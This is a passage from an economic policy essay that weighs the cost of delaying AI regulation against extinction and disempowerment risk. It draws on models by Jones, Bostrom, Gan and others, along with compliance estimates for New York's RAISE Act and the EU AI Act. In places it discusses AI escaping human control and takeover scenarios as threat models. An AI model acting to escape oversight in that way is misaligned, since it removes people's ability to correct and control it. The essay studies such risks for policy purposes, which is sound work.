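The first figure is about 3.5 percent of US output, and the last would hardly pay for a small federal office. The $1.1 trillion estimate is more than 90 times the $11 billion one. A factor of about 12 comes from the difference in probability, and a further factor of seven comes from the number of years over which the probability is spread.

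The choice of years gets much less attention than the probability, and it deserves more. Assigning all of the 4.7 percent to ten years assumes that nearly all the danger comes early. Hubinger might agree, but the superforecasters wouldn't. The last row shows that even the $11 billion is far too high for someone who shares their view of the timing.

The estimate depends least on the dollar value assigned to a life. Kearsley gives a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which would move the $1.1 trillion figure to between about $540 billion and $1.75 trillion. People who find it distasteful to put a dollar value on a life can choose almost any reasonable one without changing the result by much more than a factor of two.

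### How much of the risk would rules remove?

Nobody has measured r for any proposed AI law, and the published guesses are far apart. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at about 1.85 percent over a decade, and claim that the package would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is a relative reduction of about 5 percent, as in the table. They support the claim by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and argue that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would be a relative reduction of 27 percent.

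The number is modest, but it comes from a thought experiment, not a measurement. Most of the package has nothing to do with AI, and the AI part funds research on safety and governance rather than imposing binding rules on developers. Even if the estimate is right about research grants, Congress may learn very little from it about audits or licences.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is far more optimistic about rules and far more pessimistic about AI. It considers a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports the group's worked example, in which such a regime cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent during the period when AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. That is a 63 percent reduction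 in hazard. Replacing 5 percent with 63 percent raises the first figure in the table from $1.1 trillion to more than $13 trillion. But these probabilities are also judgments, and *Agreements Have a Clock* treats them as inputs to a scenario.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) explains why a better number is hard to get. Extra time or safety spending lowers the hazard only if the resulting safety research is effective, and nobody knows how much a month of research lowers it. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, a company has to cut the hazard of its final model by a factor of 57 to stay under a cap of roughly 1 percent a month. That takes at least 17 months with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, which is longer than the scenario allows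 for the whole development process.

Gan also separates two sources of danger that the yearly formula combines. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the companies advance, however long they take. If step hazard dominates, Congress should worry more about how many big advances companies make before a law passes than about how many months that takes. A year without big advances would add little risk, while the year before a dangerous advance might account for most of the total.

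The formula can also understate the harm from delay, because it assumes that a law protects people only while it is in force. Safety research done this year would also protect people from later, stronger models. If a law would have made companies do that research, delaying the law by a year raises the hazard in following years too, until the research catches up. A law that only makes companies report accidents has a smaller lasting effect, although regulators might learn something from early reports that they could not learn later.

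### Whose losses count

The $4,400 trillion counts only Americans and assumes that they all die. That assumption is doubtful because most of the surveys asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. The value of a statistical life doesn't cover the harm to people who survive but lose control over their future. If half the probability belongs to such outcomes, deaths account for only half of the $1.1 trillion. The other half could be too high or too low, depending on how bad disempowerment would be, and official cost-benefit analysis has no figure for that.

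The calculation also leaves out lesser catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI agents do $500 billion worth of damage online, roughly the amount Amodei fears, and that a law would remove 5 percent of that risk. A year's delay then costs another $2.5 billion. That is trivial next to $1.1 trillion, but about ninety times the $28 million in the last row of the table. For anyone who shares the superforecasters' near-term view, lesser catastrophes are a much better reason to regulate quickly than extinction is.

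If every life on Earth is valued at the same $13 million, the global loss is about 24 times the American one. Economists usually assume, however, that people in poorer countries would pay less to reduce their risks. If the value placed on a life is proportional to income, the multiple is closer to four, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. They also point out that a measure too expensive for one country may be worth paying for if several share the cost.

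Counting future generations could increase the estimated loss without limit. If humanity might otherwise last for millions of years, extinction would prevent far more people from being born than it would kill. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often make this the main reason for preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to this view but think that democratic governments can't base policy on it. First, many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Second, the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it consistently might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies where people train to rebuild civilisation.

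They show that the case for spending more doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations. Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at a deliberately low $7 million each. They assume all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent a year, the highest rate the government asks agencies to use. That leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, exceeds the package's cost on its own.

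The same is true of regulatory delay. If the $1.1 trillion figure is anywhere near right, counting unborn people would barely strengthen the case for hurrying for a legislator who already cares about the living. If the true figure is $28 million, a legislator should be suspicious of an argument that succeeds only by counting trillions of hypothetical people.

### Can a price for small risks be applied to extinction?

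The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for small changes in risk. EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and EPA's own rules typically lower people's chance of dying by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Using a figure of $4,400 trillion for avoiding extinction may seem absurd, because nobody could pay that much.

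The objection is weaker than it looks, because what matters is the size of the reduction in risk. In the most expensive row of the table, the law lowers each American's chance of dying by 0.024 percentage points in a year, or about 1 in 4,200, which is well within the range of EPA's rules. That works out to about $3,100 per person, a large amount but one that many people could pay.

*Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) calculates how the amount a person would pay per statistical life falls as the risk reduction gets larger. Its example is someone with $60,000 and a 1 percent chance of dying within the year, with a starting value of $10 million per statistical life. This person would pay $992 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is $9.9 million per life. They would pay $9,210 for a reduction of 1 in 1,000, or $9.2 million per life. They would pay $48,600 to remove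 the whole 1 percent, which is just $4.9 million per life, because they would have little money left. Hammitt doubts that anyone would pay that much, since it would mean extreme cuts in spending on things like housing and food.

So the standard price is acceptable for weak laws or modest hazards but much too high for strong measures against a large danger. If a pause removed all of the roughly 1 percent annual risk that Hubinger's figure implies, multiplying that risk by $13 million would overstate what people would pay by at least a factor of two. Hammitt notes that people can also spend more to avoid a one-time threat than they can spend every year to avoid a recurring one.

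People might pay more to reduce the risk of extinction than to reduce ordinary risks of death. Studies suggest that people pay more to avoid deaths that are dreaded, catastrophic or hard to put odds on, though Hammitt considers the evidence on the size of the effect weak. Death is also less bad for people with families partly because their children will inherit their savings, and extinction would rule that out.

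Another effect lowers the estimate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume now than to save for a future that may never come. Acknowledging the danger then weakens the incentive to prevent it. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction every year can expect to live less than ten more years on average, so surviving this year is worth less than usual. The effect is small if the risk is half a percent a year, or if the danger is concentrated in a few years, since people who survive those years could expect long lives afterwards.

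The price is also calculated as if AI were the only catastrophe people are paying to avoid. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) build on their earlier finding that decisions about different catastrophes depend on one another, so simple cost-benefit analysis can't evaluate them one at a time. If asked about each danger alone, a family might willingly pay $3,100 a year per person to reduce the danger from AI, the same for pandemics, and the same for nuclear war, but it may not be willing or able to pay for all three.

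### How much to spend against the risk

A fixed price per life doesn't account for people's limited money, so a large risk calls for a model in which each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) provides one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a ten-year period. Spending more on safety is worthwhile until the next dollar would do more good if spent on consumption.

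The baseline case assumes that the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The baseline also assumes that a life is worth $10 million, or 180 times a year's consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of US output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

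Jones gives a rough calculation that makes it less surprising to pay so much to remove a third of a percentage point of risk. By the end of the decade, the typical person will have about 30 years left to live, which are worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half a percentage point of risk is therefore worth 60 percent of a year's income. Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Its death rate was about 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output while fighting it. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

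The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of US output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending is less than half as effective | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
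| One future generation counts, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. In Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, Jones says that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now, and that 1 percent of output, over $310 billion a year, is a reasonable minimum.

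The 65 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, which are guesses, so it is not the probability that spending 1 percent is right. The most important guess is how much spending reduces the risk. The optimal amount to spend falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly to 2100, is only about 0.05 percent over the next ten years, so the optimum would also be zero with the other baseline assumptions unchanged. At this end of the range, Jones's model is less favourable to action than the delay formula because it includes the cost of safety. The formula leaves out what the law costs, so it gives a positive cost of delay whenever a law removes any risk.

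Spending is also not the same as regulating. The baseline optimum removes a third of the risk, far more than the 5 percent in the delay example, and Jones doesn't say which laws or research programmes would achieve it. The model does give one reason to start early. When the danger is twenty years away, less spending each year is enough because the years of effort add up. A society that does nothing for the first ten years has to do more in the next ten or accept more risk.

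*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches an even larger figure on a related question. In its model, a planner would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to reduce a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction to zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that survivors get an indefinitely prosperous life with advanced AI. The planner can keep all the benefits of AI while removing only the danger, which no proposed law could do.

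### How much risk to accept for growth

Jones's earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), starts from the opposite case, in which the only way to avoid the danger is to give up the benefits. Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a risk of killing everyone, and asks how large a risk society should accept.

The estimate depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling, and a very rich person gains almost nothing from another doubling.

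In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year, and each year of that growth brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, and that multiple rises as people get richer. Society should continue until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should stop at once for either value of γ, because the multiple at which to stop falls to 5, and Americans have already passed it.

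Jones then considers a single risk that society takes at the moment it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is exactly 1, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. At those values, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. The pooled estimate of 4.7 percent is just below the limit for 10 percent growth when γ is 2 but far above it when γ is 3. The 1.7 percent estimate is below the limit in both cases. When γ is 3, the answer therefore depends on how the experts' estimates are combined.

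Longer lives change the acceptable risk even more. In the last column, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra consumption soon loses much of its value, but extra years of life don't in the same way, and they can be weighed directly against the risk of losing all the years one has left. A risk of more than one in four can then be worth taking. This is a serious argument against slowing AI down, but not against a law that lowers the risk without delaying medical advances. It also depends on AI producing those advances on a scale that nobody has yet seen.

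Giving more weight to future generations can also either lower or raise the acceptable risk. It lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, and Jones discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. Few longtermists would welcome that conclusion, which assumes that humanity must either take AI's medical benefits now, with the risk, or never have them.

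Jones mentions that delaying the use of AI until the risk is lower may be better, but leaves this out of the model. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and lets the economy grow without advanced AI in the meantime. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, society should accept less risk than the table suggests.

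## Estimating what early regulation costs

The delay formula leaves out the downsides of the law itself, which can range from paying one employee's salary to, on some assumptions, losing millions of lives. The small ones are fairly well documented, but the large ones depend on how powerful AI becomes and what foreign governments do, so estimating them takes almost as much guesswork as estimating extreme risk.

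### Compliance

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and offer it in New York. It has a separate category for developers with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use or build products on other developers' models are exempt.

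The most specific cost estimate comes from *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of the law published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The article asked leading language models to read an earlier version of the Act and estimate the work involved. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time job. At $200 an hour, that is $214,000 to $562,000, at most about 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top category. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and the author suspects that official projections for such laws are too low. But even a cost ten times higher would be only about 1 percent of that company's revenue.

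California's law should cost about as much, since New York copied many of its definitions and duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Fines this small limit both what the laws can cost a company and how much they can change its behavior.

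Published figures for the EU's AI Act are higher, but most were not calculated for frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17 percent to development costs. But €400,000 is 17 percent of about €2.4 million, far less than a frontier model costs to develop. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated compliance costs of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that for a "high-risk system", the Act's category for sensitive uses such as hiring.

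*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a better estimate. It covers a draft of the general-purpose model duties, including internal and outside evaluations, technical documentation and quality management. The memo assumed that each model would need five full-time staff for three months, on San Francisco salaries. At $400,000 per person per year, that is $500,000 in staff time, plus the cost of outside evaluators. The staff time alone is half a percent of the budget for a model that costs $100 million to develop.

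The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, gives no cost figure, but much of the work it calls for may not be new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of its safety measures with what more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already adopted or promised. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities, the law adds some paperwork and requires it to keep testing. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so better figures may come soon.

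If ten frontier companies each spent $1 million a year on compliance, the total would be $10 million a year. That is less than $28 million, the previous section's lowest estimate for a year's delay. But that estimate is based on the law removing 5 percent of the hazard, and a duty to publish reports might not remove that much.

### Lost innovation

Compliance budgets don't include the products that nobody builds because of a law. Two older cases suggest that this loss can be large. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Most apps have few users, but nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, so some valuable ones were probably among those lost. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market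 fell by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that drugs work. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same period, but the decline was smaller, so the American law can't explain the whole drop.

The privacy law applied to one-person app makers as well as to Google, whereas New York's Act exempts nearly every small firm. The drug law required companies to get permission before selling anything, so its harms are a reason for caution about licensing AI models, but they are poor evidence of what reporting duties would do. Peltzman counted the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market, but concluded that patients lost more by missing effective ones.

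Thresholds can also do harm by encouraging companies to work around them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns of "avoision", conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and outright evasion. A company might keep a model just below a threshold of 10^26 operations, or reorganize so that a different firm counts as the developer. Customers could then get a worse product with no gain in public safety.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Their developers can't recall a model or monitor how people use it, so requiring either would amount to a ban. A ban might also speed up the race between companies if it led them to share less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories racing to build AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead,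 and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them, so Gan doesn't claim that today's open models have this effect. The result is still a reason to check whether a rule would push companies toward secrecy.

### The deaths that faster AI might prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI that transformed medicine might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who became known for warning about extinction, asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for that benefit. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist (a "person-affecting" view).

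Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

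In the next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of risk. But in the model, everyone also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying from other causes that year and so missing a launch they had an 80 percent chance of surviving, which is a loss of 2 points. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the best wait is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year removes 5 points of risk and the loss is little more than 1 point. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

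| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research favors an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast research also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small.

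The results change a good deal if people value distant years less than near ones. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The limit in the launch-or-never model then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom raises it to about 72 percent by supposing that life after a successful launch would be twice as good.

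Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a 1 in 40 chance of death each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the current rate of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The world's population is young, so most of its deaths lie decades ahead, whereas the model spreads them evenly. With the current death rate, if research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the highest risk at which people should launch immediately falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait from a starting risk of 4.7 percent (the pooled estimate from earlier) rises from about six months to a little over two years.

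In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers should learn fastest once they have the actual system to test, so a month's pause then removes more risk than a month's pause today. In one scenario, where the technology is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause once the system is ready is about nine months. If people could also speed up the first five years, they should do so as much as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reasoning is an argument against slowing development now, but it also implies that someone should be able to order a pause later, which no American law yet provides for.

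A person who accepts the whole framework can still favor regulation. If the risk is 4.7 percent, a rule that delays the launch by a month is worthwhile if it removes about a fifth of a percentage point of risk. The illustrative law in the previous section, which removes 5 percent of the risk, would remove slightly more than that. Using the current death rate instead of Bostrom's, the same law would justify a delay of about four months.

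### Replies to Bostrom

The most common objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. In the discussion following the paper, one critic argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view is only one part of a sensible outlook and that his earlier papers explored the opposite view. Another commenter defends the approach, arguing from falling birth rates and ordinary political debate that people care little about distant descendants. Even if that is true, people can want humanity to continue without giving trillions of unborn people equal weight, and the paper gives that wish no value.

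Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, also doubts that existing people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that ordinary people, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would respond with disbelief, not with 95 percent or even 1 percent. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection, conceding that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. In a version of the model that includes this kind of caution, the best waits are somewhat longer, but when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is still only 1.1 years.

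Haggstrom's other complaint is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a permanent ban, so he proposes asking for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replies to such critics that a patient still needs an analysis of the odds before deciding on surgery. That is true, but a patient can refuse surgery, while people who would rather keep their 40 years can't opt out of someone else's launch. The young also have more to lose than the old. Bostrom acknowledges that the elderly, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait.

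Better medicine might also arrive without superintelligence. If death rates fell sharply before launch, far fewer people would die during a delay. In one scenario with a 50 percent risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom includes such scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are, although their likelihood matters a great deal for the case against delay. The model also omits outcomes worse than death, such as a future in which a few people use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

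### China and relocation

A rule can make the world less safe if it only changes who builds dangerous systems. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could reduce safety. Work could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into military programs with less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, which would be riskier than steady progress.

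Moving offices would do little to help a developer escape New York's Act, because the Act applies to developers that offer their models in the state. It is harder to enforce abroad. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that if a Chinese developer has no presence in the United States, New York's attorney general has no practical means of getting its records or collecting a fine. The law firm asks whether the Act therefore puts American companies at a disadvantage. It does, but if compliance takes about one full-time employee, the disadvantage is far too small to decide the competition between the United States and China.

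In Gan's scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Halving the share of computing power they devote to capability research slows this by only about four months, because their stock of chips keeps growing. Four months may still be a lot, since Bostrom thinks any lead the front company has is only a few months.

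Gan's model also shows why it matters that a rule binds everyone. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way. A common rule would stretch the period from 18 to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's pessimistic guesses, so the comparison is more informative than the levels. An American law would bind every American laboratory but no Chinese one, so its effect would fall somewhere between that of one company's restraint and that of a common rule.

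Whether China would keep racing depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, with the risk of catastrophe set at 15 percent. Each state does best to pause if the expected harm from catastrophe exceeds its threshold. If the expected harm is below both states' thresholds, both race, even if they expect the race to end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. If the catastrophe would be severe enough, neither gains by racing. A state that is well ahead may also pause by itself, since it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose.

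Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is therefore most convincing when extreme risk is low, because being first is worth much less if the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. Someone who thinks the risk is small can put the rivalry first without contradicting themselves, but they have to defend that estimate and can't use the rivalry to avoid discussing it.

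### When weak rules lower safety

Rules can also backfire without a foreign rival. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer invests in safety first, and the downstream firm can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

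Suppose that a developer and a downstream firm split revenue equally, that revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and that each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to make sure the product reaches 0.49. The developer adds nothing, because it knows the downstream firm will still make a tiny profit if it does all the work itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the downstream firm's falls to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

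In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, reducing safety by up to a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one at or above 0.5 can't backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the basic version of their model, some weak minimum will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. For this to happen, the rule must apply only to the downstream firm, and that firm must be able to supply whatever safety the developer leaves out.

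Setting minimum safety levels for both companies avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They would not do this without the law, because once the developer had invested, the downstream firm would earn more by doing less than it had promised unless it was legally bound. This is one answer to Trump's question about why company heads would ask for regulation, though the suspicion that they want to keep out competitors could also be right.

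The model is a better argument against regulating only the uses of AI than against frontier laws. The backfire occurs when rules cover the companies that build on AI models but not the developers, and New York's Act does the reverse. The model also assumes that a downstream firm can make up for missing safety, which is doubtful for extreme risk. A company that makes a tutoring app can filter bad answers, but it can't fix an AI model that acts to escape human control.

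### McGinnis and Thierer against regulating for extinction

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early case against this kind of regulation in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that no one could verify a worldwide ban, because AI research needs little more than programmers and computers, and that governments would have a military incentive to cheat. Countries that obeyed the ban would then be vulnerable to those that didn't. He also doubted that regulators could tell dangerous research from harmless research. Instead of regulation, he wanted the government to fund work on making AI friendly to humans.

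Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly that basing policy on hypothetical disasters will prevent the best outcomes. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he warns that enforcing worldwide limits on computing would require surveillance and perhaps military force, which could themselves lead to catastrophe. He prefers flexible standards and existing law, with new rules where specific harms appear.

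McGinnis's point about verification has weakened since 2010. Frontier development now depends on huge data centers, which are much easier to find than a few programmers, though more efficient algorithms could make small sites dangerous again. Funding safety research is worthwhile but may not be enough. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

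Thierer's warning about enforcement is serious, and Bostrom also worries that a global ban could lead toward totalitarian control. But correcting harms after they appear works only if people survive them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against a possible extinction threat without waiting for scientific certainty. Even if they are right, governments would still have to decide which measure to choose. McGinnis and Thierer object mostly to a ban or a global regime, and those objections are weak against a law that makes companies report serious accidents.

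### Reporting duties and slowdowns

| Cost | Reporting duties | Mandatory audits | A pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Roughly one employee per company | Higher, depending on the audit | Monitoring of data centers and chips |
| Lost innovation | Small if small firms are exempt | Larger if auditors can block a release | Large |
| Delayed medical benefits | Close to none | Weeks or months if a release has to wait | Up to the length of the pause, or longer |
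| Ground lost to China | Negligible | Small unless releases wait | Possibly decisive if China continues |
| Work moving elsewhere | Unlikely | Possible | Likely without an international agreement |

Audits could delay AI's benefits by almost any amount between the delays from the other two measures. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race. The accord should therefore delay benefits very little, but for the same reason it can't provide the safety that comes from slowing down. An audit that a company must pass before release could cause real delay, depending on how often auditors withhold approval and for how long.

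The largest costs of regulation, such as delaying a cure for ageing, and the largest dangers, such as human extinction, both depend on whether someone builds superintelligence. If the chance of that is 10 percent, we multiply both the lives it might save and the lives it might take by 10 percent, so their ratio stays the same. Critics who dismiss extinction because they think AI will never be that powerful can't also count a delayed cure for ageing as a cost of regulation. Advocates of a pause are also inconsistent if they take the danger for granted but dismiss the cures as marketing.

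The overlap is not complete. Weaker AI might still find new drugs, or help someone make a biological weapon. Someone can also consistently believe that superintelligence will come and that it will be easy to control, but they have to argue for the second claim separately, because the first doesn't imply it. Companies pay compliance costs whether or not any of these forecasts come true.

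## Deciding whether to wait for better evidence

Much about both the danger and the rules is guesswork, so a legislator may want to wait for better evidence. If she votes against a bill this year, she can still vote for it next year, when she may know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value." Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence comes in time to use and not too much goes wrong in the meantime.

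### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI agents are dangerous. If they are, they have a 7.5 percent chance of doing $400 billion of damage in each of the next two periods, which would be survivable. A law would prevent the damage. It costs $10 billion whenever Congress passes it, and Congress can't get the money back. At the end of the first period, everyone finds out whether the agents are dangerous.

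If Congress waits, the expected damage in the first period is 0.2 × 0.075 × $400 billion, or $6 billion. Congress then passes the law only if the agents prove dangerous, which adds an expected $2 billion.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now | $10 billion | None | $10 billion |
| Wait, and pass it if the agents prove dangerous | $6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
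| Never pass it | $6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |

If Congress could learn nothing by waiting, it would do best to pass the law now. Waiting costs $2 billion less than passing it now, and that difference is the option value of waiting.

In this example, waiting is better because the expected cost of delay, given earlier as $6 billion in damage, is less than the $8 billion Congress can expect to save by not passing an unnecessary law. That saving is less than the law's full $10 billion cost because the chance that the law is not needed is 80 percent.

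This result is sensitive to the chance of damage in the first period and to the quality of the evidence. If the chance of damage is above 10 percent, Congress should act now. If dangerous agents have an even chance of showing no sign of danger in the first period, Congress will sometimes wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the law, and waiting then costs $10 billion, the same as acting now.

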